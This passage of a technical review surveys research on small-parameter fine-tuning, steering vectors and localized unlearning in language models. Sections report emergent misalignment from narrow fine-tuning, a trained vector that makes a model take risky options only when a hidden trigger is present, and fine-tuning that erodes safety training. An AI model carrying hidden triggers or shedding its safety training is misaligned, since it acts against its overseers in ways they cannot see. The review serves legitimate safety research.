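| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 64.2 | 52.7 | 623 | 824 |

The caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions from the MSCOCO dataset. Norm-only training was far better than full training in some cases and far worse in others. Full training left the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 well below the 7-billion one on perception, so it may have been a weak baseline. The experiment still shows that gains can help a language model use a new kind of input, once a connector has translated that input into vectors the model can process.

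Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on math problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct answer. They reported that its overall score rose from 40.5 to 44.9 with full training, but to 41.8 when they trained only the norms. From this and similar results, they argue that reinforcement learning needs some minimum number of trainable parameters, which they call an "expressivity floor".

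Those overall scores don't match the individual benchmarks. The unweighted average of the six listed accuracies is 36.6 before training, 38.8 after full training and 36.1 after norm-only training. By that measure, norm-only training did not improve accuracy, and neither did an ordinary LoRA adapter with hundreds of times as many parameters, which also averaged 36.6.

The learning rate may be part of the reason. Yin and colleagues used 0.00001 for every method, so an Adam-type optimizer could move a gain by only about 0.01 over 1,024 steps. ValizadehAslani and Liang had tried rates 10 to 100 times as high for their norm-only runs. The result may therefore reflect small steps more than any limit on how much gains can change behavior.

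### One trained vector per layer

The clearest results for language models come from biases that the original models don't have. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all of a model's weights and added one trainable vector to the residual stream at the end of every layer:

$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + s_\ell$$

The vector s_ℓ is the same for every token and prompt, so it is equivalent to a bias on the layer's last MLP matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 32 vectors contain 131,072 numbers, half as many as the model's norm gains.

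The team trained the vectors with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, or on MATH, which has harder competition problems. This is the percentage of correct answers when training and testing used the same dataset:

| Model | GSM8K before | Full training | Vectors only | MATH before | Full training | Vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 |
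| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 |

The team also trained on each dataset and tested on the other, which gave 16 comparisons. The vectors did better than full training in five, tied in one and did worse in ten, with differences ranging from 7.9 points better to 6.9 points worse. Where the vectors did worse, rank-4 adapters, which can respond differently to different inputs, usually came closer to full training.

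Much of the rise from 1.1 to 70.4 percent in Llama-3.1-8B probably reflects a change in how the model answers rather than a new skill. The reward counted only correct answers placed inside a "boxed" marker, which a base model not trained to follow instructions rarely writes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, started at 66.0 percent. Its improvement to 87.2 percent is more informative because it matched full training without changing the original weights.

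Sinii and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model already had the reasoning ability and the vectors only strengthened it. They state as a working assumption that a vector can't create new features. This assumption is plausible here, but training gains and biases did give the random image networks a new ability. A constant vector also passes through all later layers, where it can change how the model processes a problem as well as how it writes the answer.

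The experiments covered a narrow range of training settings, so full training might have done better with other settings in the cases where vectors beat it.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W as follows:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_iP_i\Big)V^{T}$$

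U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W, usually two, and the P_i are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers v_i, which several adapted matrices can share. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, 196 in total, so training 13 numbers means each one controls about 15 matrices.

After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 91 percent of problems correctly with 13 trained parameters and 95 percent with 120. Morris and colleagues give its starting accuracy as 76 percent, though their results also include another team's baseline of 88.2 percent for the same model. In runs on the harder MATH problems, the model's average score across six math tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained parameters, 53.2 with 196 and 55.2 with full training, so training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the improvement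 from training all 7.6 billion.

At 16 bits each, 13 numbers hold 208 bits, far too few to describe how to solve word problems, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the model already. Morris and colleagues suggest that training mainly changed the model's style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions. The effect depends on the model. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer numbers to approach their best score.

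TinyLoRA is strong evidence against judging an update's influence by the number of trained parameters. Its 13 trained parameters can change billions of weights in the large matrices, but they don't change the gains, so the result is not evidence about norms or biases.

More trainable parameters can also make the result worse. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. A rank-1 adapter with 2.7 million parameters scored 79.3 percent on a set of hard math problems, while a rank-128 adapter with 348 million scored 4.7 percent. Larger batches didn't prevent the failure. Thinking Machines saw no such collapse in its own setup, so the problem is probably in how Kazakov and Javat trained the adapters, not a general limit on large ones.

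### When fine-tuning acts like a constant vector

Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes has much the same effect as adding a vector, even when it could make more complicated changes. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that draw broader conclusions than their training data states. For example, a model trained to choose the risky option in many invented situations may later describe itself as a risk-taker, although no training example described it that way.

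The team trained a LoRA adapter on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vector it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For three kinds of task, almost all of these vectors lay along one line. The team then trained a single vector from scratch, without an adapter, and it produced the broader conclusions at least as well as LoRA did.

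However, "constant" is only approximately right. Vectors along one line can still differ in length or point in opposite directions. In two of the tasks, the team added the trained vector only at certain tokens. One of these tasks gave the model distances from "City 12345" to real cities and tested whether it could name the hidden city, with the vector added only at the codename's tokens. A real bias would affect every token, so it could replace this vector only if the model had some other way to recognize the codename. Gemma 3 also normalizes the MLP's output after the vector is added, so the vector's final size depends on the token.

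Another of their tasks suggests that a constant can nevertheless produce conditional behavior. The team trained a model to choose risky options only when a trigger was present in the prompt. A single vector, always added at the last token, learned to do this almost perfectly on new examples, though neither it nor LoRA made the model reliably report that it had a trigger. The likely explanation involves attention. Leaving aside normalization, adding s changes the last token's query from q to q + W_Q s, so its match with an earlier token's key k changes by

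$$(W_Qs)\cdot k$$

This change differs for each earlier token. If the trigger's key aligns with W_Q s, the model attends more to the trigger. When the team restored the original queries, the trigger stopped working. The query biases in models such as Qwen2 could in principle have the same effect, because they add a fixed vector directly to every query.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) applies the same approach to models trained either to write insecure code or to steer a conversation toward a secret word.

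### New facts are harder

Small updates do much worse when training has to supply more information. When Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on worked solutions instead of using reinforcement learning, training 13 parameters brought it only to 83 percent on GSM8K, and training 120 brought it to 84. Matching reinforcement learning took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. They attribute the difference to how much information each kind of training supplies. A reward adds at most one bit per attempt, while a written solution requires the model to learn from every token, including details that don't matter.

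Learning new facts is probably closer to learning from written solutions, because a model generally can't infer one arbitrary fact from another. If parameters store about 2 bits each, as Allen-Zhu and Li estimated, the 32 vectors for Llama-3.1-8B could hold a few thousand invented biographies at most. The vectors would also have to make each fact available only for relevant prompts, even though their values are the same for every prompt.

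The City 12345 task is consistent with this, even though one vector taught the model a new fact. The model already knew about the real city, so the vector only had to connect a new name to that knowledge, and the team decided in advance where to add it. There seem to be no direct measurements of how many new facts a model can learn through its norms or biases.

Very small updates are useful for testing unlearning because they can add much less new information than the updates in an ordinary relearning test. If one brings back thousands of detailed answers, the new training is less likely to have supplied them.

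### Constant offsets in 31 fine-tuned models

A successful added vector shows what a constant could do, but not what ordinary fine-tuning did. To study the latter, *One Offset, Many Models* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) examined 31 published models that 26 groups had built from three open base models. All were "decision models", which read a record such as a customer's order and choose one of a few labels.

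Dang and Ngo separated each fine-tuned change ΔW into a constant part and a part that depends on the input:

$$\Delta W x = \Delta W\bar{x} + \Delta W(x-\bar{x})$$

Here x is the matrix's input and x̄ is its average over a set of prompts. Suppose ΔW = (2, 1) and the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 2). The change adds 2 to the output for the first input and 4 for the second. The average input is (1, 1), so the constant part, or offset, is 3. The remaining part is −1 for the first input and +1 for the second.

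Dang and Ngo then tested each part alone. Of the 31 models, 22 had gained 8 to 25 points over their base on a collection of 36 benchmarks. In 20 of those 22, the offset alone produced a gain of 4.5 to 10.7 points. Adding the average offset from several groups' models to an untouched base raised its score by 8.8 to 10.5 points. Directly adjusting the base model's preference for each answer label added at most 1.2 points, so the offset wasn't just correcting a habit of choosing certain letters.

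These offsets differed slightly from ordinary biases because each matrix had one constant for the final position, where the model answers, and another for all earlier positions. Using a single constant for every position weakened the offset by up to 4.2 points.

However, those 22 models kept a median of 94 percent of their gain without the offset. Across the models that followed the general pattern, the input-dependent part also corrected a median of 80 percent of the answers that the offset corrected. Deleting the offset would therefore have removed very little of the behavior, even though the offset could produce much of it. The strongest models also gained another 11.6 to 16.1 points from skills that no constant reproduced.

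In two models with large gains, the offsets lowered the score by 2.3 and 10.5 points. Offsets from 12 models fine-tuned for other purposes raised the score by at most 2.0 points. So constant offsets seem common in this kind of fine-tuning but are not universal, and their usefulness depends on the purpose of the training.

### Broad misalignment from a small set of directions

The same question arises for harmful tendencies. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports this effect in a range of settings, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models and models without safety training.

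*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces broad misalignment after harmful fine-tuning to a small set of directions in the residual stream that the model already had. Without intervention, 27.7 percent of the fine-tuned model's judged answers were misaligned. Removing those directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the chosen directions to the original model also produced broad misalignment without any fine-tuning, and when they were added strongly enough, the rate exceeded that of the fine-tuned model.

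The researchers also removed the same directions from the weight gradients instead of the activations. This had no effect, so restricting a weight update does not necessarily prevent a behavior. One possible reason is that weight changes in other directions can still push activations into the harmful directions as they pass through later layers.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests constant vectors more directly. Its vectors are the average difference in activations, at each layer, between a base model and a narrowly fine-tuned one on the same prompts. Adding them during use produced broad misalignment without further training. Adding a constant vector can therefore be enough to bring out a harmful tendency, but this doesn't mean that fine-tuning stored the tendency in a bias term.

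Small updates might favor broad changes in behavior. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, suggests, as a hypothesis, that changing a model's general personality may be easier with a constrained method such as LoRA than teaching it a specific skill. If so, an update with few parameters isn't necessarily narrow or safe.

### Does an added vector have a matching parameter?

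Llama-3.1-8B's linear layers have no biases, so the vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained don't correspond to any of its parameters, and no one designing an unlearning method for Llama could have overlooked them. GPT-2's MLP output biases would be a closer match to these vectors.

A model without biases can still produce nearly constant vectors through its weight matrices. Suppose the inputs to a matrix stay close to some average vector m. To add a vector b, training can change the matrix by

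$$\Delta W = \frac{b\,m^{T}}{m^{T}m}$$

This adds exactly b for the input m and nearly b for similar inputs. The effect looks like that of a bias, but it comes from a weight matrix, which ordinary editing methods can modify. The offsets in Dang and Ngo's models arise this way.

Norm gains could also play this role, but only under certain conditions. Raising the gain on coordinate i by δ changes the next matrix's output by

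$$\delta\,\hat{x}_i\,W_i$$

where x̂_i is the normalized coordinate and W_i is the matrix's column for it. For most coordinates, x̂_i varies from token to token, so the change isn't constant. An outlier coordinate that keeps nearly the same large value could be an exception. In the earlier example, where normalization left the outlier at 61, raising its gain from 0.004 to 0.008 would add about 0.24 times that column wherever the outlier had that value. This follows from the formula, but none of the studies discussed here tested whether real models use gains this way.

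Dang and Ngo come closest to measuring how much fine-tuned behavior comes from the small components. For the 22 models that improved by at least 8 points, they took only the parameters outside the weight matrices, mainly norm gains and embeddings, from the fine-tuned model. These alone produced between −3 and +5 percent of the improvement. In models built with low-rank adapters, the norm gains had probably not changed, so the result there is unsurprising. They also kept the fine-tuned norm gains and embeddings in place when they tested the offset and the input-dependent part, so the norm gains could still matter in combination with the changed matrices.

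## Does editing the right parameters make a removal last?

Where a model stores a fact is a poor guide to where an edit works best. The evidence that editing the right location makes a removal last longer is more encouraging, but thin. None of the experiments on where to edit tested norm gains, so they provide only indirect evidence about the small components.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

ROME and MEMIT edit layers chosen partly by causal tracing, which restores saved activations to see which of them bring back a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked this choice fact by fact. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knows, they traced how strongly the MLPs around each layer carried the fact, then used ROME to replace it at nine different layers. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for instance in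 layers 16 to 20.

Tracing is a poor guide to where ROME will edit a fact successfully. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing strength and edit success was −0.13. Across all nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

These figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem. ROME achieved on average more than 96 percent of the possible improvement at every layer except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to predict.

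In a second round of tests, Hase and colleagues used four editing methods and varied the goal of the edit. One variant, fact erasure, lowers the probability of the true answer, which is close to what unlearning does. The choice of layer explained less of the variation this time, 58.5 percent on average, but tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Tracing helped most when the editing task copied the tracing setup by adding noise to the subject's tokens.

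Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute, but the old contributions may remain after the edit. The team measured the model's answers right after each edit, so their results don't show whether the old fact would return with further training.

### Unlearning in the wrong place

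Unlearning allows a stricter test, because researchers can first store the knowledge in known parameters. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) did this with value vectors, the columns of an MLP's output matrix. Each value vector is what one hidden unit of the MLP adds to the residual stream when that unit is active.

They trained two models on TOFU's retain set with all parameters free. They then trained only a random 10 percent of the value vectors on the forget set, so everything the model learned about the forget set's fictional authors had to be stored in them. From that same starting point, they unlearned the forget set twice, once allowing changes only to those vectors and once only to an equally large random set of other vectors.

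Throughout each run, the team measured how well the model could still reproduce the forget set and the retain set. The score below is the area under the resulting curve, where 1 means perfect forgetting with nothing else lost. WGA is a form of gradient ascent, and DPO, like NPO, trains the model to disprefer the old answers.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, right region | Llama-3.1-8B, wrong region | OLMo2-7B, right region | OLMo2-7B, wrong region |
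|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Editing the right region did better than editing the wrong one in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. A second measure also showed no significant difference, and the smallest p-value in all 16 tests was 0.31. With five random seeds per comparison, the tests could easily have missed a small advantage, but probably not a large one.

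Methods that try to find the right region did even worse. Lee and colleagues got better results on both models when they restricted NPO to a random 10 percent of value vectors than when they restricted it to the 10 percent ranked highest by MemFlex or either of two other methods. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of choosing columns on a dataset derived from TOFU. Its published margins imply that choosing columns at random beat seven of the nine other methods, with both NPO and SimNPO.

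Lee and colleagues also trained each region directly to make every MLP's output match that of a model that had never seen the forget set. The wrong region could be trained to match those outputs about as well as the right one. To see how this is possible, suppose learning a fact added a vector d to value vector 1, and units 1 and 2 both have an activity of 1 whenever the model reads about the fact. Subtracting d from value vector 1 undoes the change. Subtracting d from value vector 2 instead gives the same output on that text, because the two changes cancel.

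In the second case, however, value vector 1 still contains d, so d would return to the output if a text activated unit 1 without unit 2, or if later training weakened unit 2. Output scores on the forget set can't show whether d was removed or only cancelled. A relearning test might, but Lee and colleagues measured only the balance between forgetting and retention.

### LACUNA: personal data in known weights

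LACUNA, which Boglioni and colleagues released in July 2026, combines a known storage location with further fine-tuning after unlearning. The team divided 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. They then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

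Three groups became the forget set and three became the retain set, so the data to remove was in a known 15 percent of the eligible weights. For each type of data, such as email addresses, the final test used 100 people from the forget set and 100 from the retain set. The model had demonstrably memorized that data for all 200 people.

To measure precision, the team gave each weight a score for how unlearning had changed it. They then calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a random weight from inside the forget region scores higher than a random weight from outside it:

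$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{inside}} > s_{\text{outside}})$$

A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The team tried several scoring rules, including some that check whether unlearning reversed the change from learning the data, and counted each method's best result.

They compared AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO with an oracle that was given the location of the data. The oracle used gradient difference, a much simpler loss than SimNPO's, but could change only the forget region. The table below shows the results for email addresses, including the change in percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

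| Method | AUC, 1B | Answer tokens still correct, 1B | AUC, 7B | Answer tokens still correct, 7B | MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 0.500 | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 0.500 | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 0.512 | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 0.911 | 1.6% | −1.5 |

The AUCs were almost the same for the other three types of data. SimNPO lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points in all four cases, while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5. Knowing the location therefore made it possible to remove the data with a crude loss function and little damage to the model.

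The AUCs themselves are less informative. The oracle's AUC is high by design, because the oracle couldn't change anything outside the region. Its AUC may fall short of 1 because some of the weights it was allowed to change never moved, perhaps due to rounding. The scores of AlphaEdit and MemFlex were also nearly inevitable, because the forget region consists of single weights scattered at random through the model, and a method that edits whole matrices or modules can't pick them out.

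The team then attacked each unlearned model by fine-tuning it on questions about other people it had memorized, who belonged to neither set. They counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's details appeared at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and the oracle leaked least.

SimNPO was an exception for phone numbers and driver's license numbers, where it was as resistant as the oracle. MemFlex was also an exception on the 7B model, where it leaked no phone numbers. Overall, the 7B model leaked much less than the 1B model, which could mean either that the removal was more thorough or that the attack was too weak for the larger model.

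LACUNA can't show whether the norms matter, because its regions exclude them, along with the input embeddings and the last two transformer blocks. Text about the invented people therefore never changed a norm gain directly. The oracle's success shows that editing matrices can be enough when training on the data changed only matrices, but in ordinary training every example can change the gains too.

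The attack trained only low-rank adapters in the last two blocks, which normally leaves every norm gain as it was after unlearning. So leaked data could come back without any change to the gains, although the unchanged gains might still have helped to preserve it. Neither model memorized the data reliably when each group had only 1 or 2 percent of the eligible weights. Norm gains are a far smaller share than that, so they probably couldn't reliably hold such data alone. This evidence is weak because the groups were made of randomly scattered weights, which have a different function from gains.

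### Was it precision that made the removal last?

The location of an edit could plausibly affect whether a removal lasts. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, distinguish the MLPs that look up facts about a subject from the later components that extract the fact needed to answer a question. If an edit blocks only the extraction, the fact still enters the residual stream, and an attacker may find another way to read it out. They therefore hypothesized that edits to the lookup stage would be more robust.

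LACUNA's results fit this idea but don't establish it. AlphaEdit and SimNPO differed by only 0.015 in AUC on the 1B model, yet AlphaEdit leaked far more email addresses. Something other than precision must explain that difference, most likely that AlphaEdit never removed much in the first place. The oracle also used a different loss from SimNPO, damaged the model less, and changed fewer weights, any of which could have affected how much it leaked.

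Lee and colleagues ran a control that applied the same loss to a wrong region of the same size, but they didn't follow it with a relearning test. Boglioni and colleagues ran an attack without that control. Combining the two designs would show whether the location of an edit makes the removal last.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) studies the unlearning of knowledge that models acquired in normal training. In two open models, it identifies parameter vectors that encode hundreds of specific concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

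Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, tested a localized unlearning method on the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. To find the relevant modules, they swapped activations between hazardous prompts and matched harmless ones. In Qwen3-8B, the top 20 percent of modules accounted for about 58 percent of the measured effect. Editing 1 percent of the weights lowered average WMDP accuracy from 62.1 to 41.2 percent and kept 96.1 percent of general performance. Editing 5 percent lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 38.8 percent, and kept 91.8 percent of general performance.

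Das and Roy retrained several unlearned models that all started at about 40 percent on WMDP. The model unlearned with their method recovered more slowly than the others but still regained a substantial part of the knowledge. Their method also steers its changes away from directions that matter for general tasks, so we can't attribute the slower recovery only to which parameters it edits.

### Needed, stored, and best to edit

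These findings seem to conflict only if three questions are treated as one: which parts a model needs to give an answer, which weights store the information, and where a change removes it with the fewest drawbacks. *Where Identity Lives* (Ko, Jang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing all three for the same kind of knowledge. It studies models that process both images and text and had learned to connect invented people's faces with facts about them.

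They used causal tracing to answer the first question and found strong effects from MLPs in early to middle layers at the image tokens, and from attention in later layers at the last token before the answer.

For the second, they copied weights from a model that knew the people into one that didn't. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, copying only the MLP weights restored about 80 percent as much as copying both the MLP and attention weights, and copying only the attention weights restored 58 percent. These percentages add up to more than 100, so the MLP and attention weights apparently store overlapping information. Copying the norm gains would probably have shown nothing, because the team had used low-rank adapters to teach the model about the people.

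For the third question, they ran the same unlearning procedure on different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Layers updated | Correct answers about people to forget | Correct answers about people to retain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| MLPs with the strongest tracing effect | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| MLPs with a middling effect | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| MLPs with the weakest effect | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Random MLPs | 0.7% | 0.7% |
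| Attention around its tracing peak | 74.0% | 76.5% |

Updating attention barely reduced the target knowledge, even though attention had a strong tracing peak and, at least in LLaVA, held a good part of the information. Within the MLPs, tracing was a useful guide to which layers to update. This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who tested whether tracing predicts the best layer for each fact, because Ko and colleagues ranked layers by their average effect over many questions.

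The ranking may depend on the training settings. Updating random MLPs or those with the weakest effect destroyed the model, and these choices might have done better with gentler training. The team also used one seed for all runs.

Ko and colleagues also ran a relearning test on their full method, which confines NPO to the best MLPs and adds a loss that preserves the model's visual understanding of the images. After fine-tuning on 10 to 30 percent of the forgotten people, the model regained an average of 2.3 points on the rest, compared with 8.7 for ordinary NPO and 19.7 for gradient ascent. A method that updated all layers but also used retain data came close, at 4.3, so editing a precise location may not be the only way to make a removal fairly durable.

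A controlled experiment by Qian and colleagues shows even more clearly that the place where a fact is stored isn't always the best place to edit. They taught Qwen2.5-7B synthetic facts through either its original weights or a low-rank adapter. Their test identified where each fact was stored almost perfectly (AUC 0.981). But when they unlearned 36 facts with NPO, editing where the fact was stored worked better in only 17 cases.

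Editing the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, including facts that weren't stored there. If half the facts were stored in each place, as the team's 18 matched pairs suggest, the better place to edit would match the storage location in about half the cases. That level of agreement doesn't by itself show that storage location is useless to a developer.

The three questions could also have different answers for norm gains. BERT depends on its outlier gains and biases, but that doesn't show whether changing them is a good way to remove a behavior. To find out, a developer would have to change them, compare the result with that of an equally large change elsewhere, and then try to bring the behavior back.

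### Locations that move

Even a correct location can become outdated, because training changes how a model does a task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed this process in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning. At each step, they looked for the task's circuit, the smallest set of weight matrices and connections that reproduces the model's behavior on it. To measure how far the circuit had moved, they added up the changes in the causal effect I of every connection from matrix i to matrix j:

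$$\text{distance} = \sum_{i\to j}\left|I_{\text{before}}(i\to j)-I_{\text{after}}(i\to j)\right|$$

Circuits changed considerably during fine-tuning, even for tasks the model already did well. In one task involving gender, fine-tuning replaced many of the critical components even though accuracy was above 85 percent from the start. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLPs. A map of a circuit made before an edit should therefore stay more accurate for factual knowledge, which depends mainly on MLPs, than for skills that depend on attention. Chen and colleagues argue that this is why localization has appeared to work in knowledge editing and unlearning.

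They suggest that MLPs move less because having far more parameters makes their knowledge harder to shift. But size may not be the reason, as in Thinking Machines' comparison of adapters. The circuits contain only weight matrices, so any change in the role of a norm gain would show up, if at all, as a change in the matrices around it.

Unlearning is a form of training too, so the best place to edit may change while it runs. Qian and colleagues tested this by pausing unlearning partway through and checking whether swapping up to 10 percent of the chosen columns helped. On their TOFU dataset, the swaps raised the score, which subtracts collateral damage from forgetting, by only 0.002 to 0.005. On LACUNA with gradient difference, the gain was 0.16 on total scores of around 100. The swaps improved six of the twelve LACUNA runs and left the other six unchanged. They couldn't make a run worse,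 because keeping the original columns was always an option.

The choice of loss mattered more. The sets of columns that Qian and colleagues selected for NPO and SimNPO overlapped by only about a quarter. The right parameters to edit can therefore depend on which loss the developer plans to use.

### Can safety be located and protected?

Safety training poses the opposite problem, since developers want a behavior to survive later fine-tuning. An early and influential attempt to locate safe behavior in a model's weights, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), found that the weights critical to safety were sparse. But freezing those weights did not stop fine-tuning from eroding the model's safety. Ablation had identified weights that safe behavior needed, while fine-tuning could undo the behavior by changing other weights, which can alter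 the frozen weights' inputs or cancel their outputs.

Perhaps safety depends on directions that run through many weights rather than on particular ones. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and found the main directions of the difference in each matrix. If these directions encoded safety specifically, a developer could fine-tune the model on new data and then remove the harmful part of the update:

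$$\tilde\Delta = (I-U_kU_k^{T})\,\Delta$$

Here Δ is the change made by fine-tuning, and the columns of U_k are the k strongest safety directions.

The team tried this after fine-tuning on math problems with 20 percent harmful examples mixed in. Removing more directions made the models less harmful but also removed what they had learned about math. Removing the supposed safety directions was no more selective than removing random ones.

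The reverse test gave similar results. When the team kept only the part of the mixed update in the strongest quarter of the directions, Qwen2.5-3B retained 3 of its 12 points of improvement in math and 0.11 points of its 0.52-point rise on a 1-to-5 harmfulness scale. The 1.5B model retained a larger share of its math improvement than of its rise in harmfulness, and the 7B model did the opposite, so these directions didn't consistently hold more of one effect than the other.

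Ponkshe and colleagues then compared the main directions of different updates. Harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with fine-tuning on math. The researchers had expected it to overlap most with safety training, since the two push the same behavior in opposite directions. They conclude that the model learns easily in these shared directions, whatever it is learning. The result doesn't rule out a nonlinear separation, or one that these comparisons weren't designed to detect.

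As defined, the filter also misses changes to norm gains. The team sets k as a fraction of the smaller side of each matrix, rounded down. A gain vector treated as a matrix has only one column, so any fraction below 1 gives k = 0 and the filter removes nothing. If the code follows the formula, every harmful change to a gain passed through, even when the filter removed 99 percent of the directions in the large matrices. Those changes may have been too small to matter. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data, resetting only its gains to their earlier values, and measuring whether it becomes safer.

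## When removed knowledge returns, what brings it back?

Removed knowledge usually returns because unlearning only made it harder to reach. Training on other forgotten facts, or even on unrelated text, can bring it back, and so can rounding the weights without training. Unlearning tends to change a model along broad directions that many texts share, and further training easily reverses these changes. Knowledge can return while the norm gains stay fixed, but none of the studies discussed here tests whether it can return through gains or biases alone.

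### Hidden or erased?

A relearning test proves little if the new training could have supplied the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024) rule this out with a stricter test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They randomly split the facts to be removed into two sets, T and V, and unlearn both, then fine-tune the model on T and measure its accuracy on V.

The facts in T and V have to be independent, so that knowing T doesn't help to guess V. If a model trained on T then answers questions about V correctly, it must be using knowledge still in its weights, because T contained no information about V.

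Deeb and Roger define erasure in terms of information. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the true year had been 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights would then be no different, apart from the randomness of training.

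They tested Llama 3 8B on facts from pretraining, namely the years of historical events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. T had 628 questions and V had 157. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences, using gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, then retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. Their main measure was

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after training on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after training on }T}$$

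The recovery rate was above 88 percent for all three methods when unlearning reduced accuracy on the retain set by at most 5 percent. That figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing among four answers gives 25 percent. If the original model scored 70 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of 61.6 percent, or about 81 percent of the original model's margin over guessing. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut retain accuracy to 25 percent, training on T restored much of the knowledge of historical dates.

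Deeb and Roger used invented birthdays as a control. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2 percent on V after training on T, so T revealed very little about V. After Llama had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning, gradient difference and wrong-answer training removed them much more successfully, with recovery rates below 35 percent, but RMU's rate was still high. Benchmarks that add facts by fine-tuning, as TOFU does, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

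Another of Deeb and Roger's experiments comes close to the situation that worries critics of selective edits. They taught the model birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, then made it unlearn them while freezing the first half, so the layers that had learned the facts never changed during unlearning. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83. Evidently, an edit that leaves out the parameters holding a fact can hide the fact without removing it. But this edit left out half of the model's layers, which is far more than a few hundred thousand gains.

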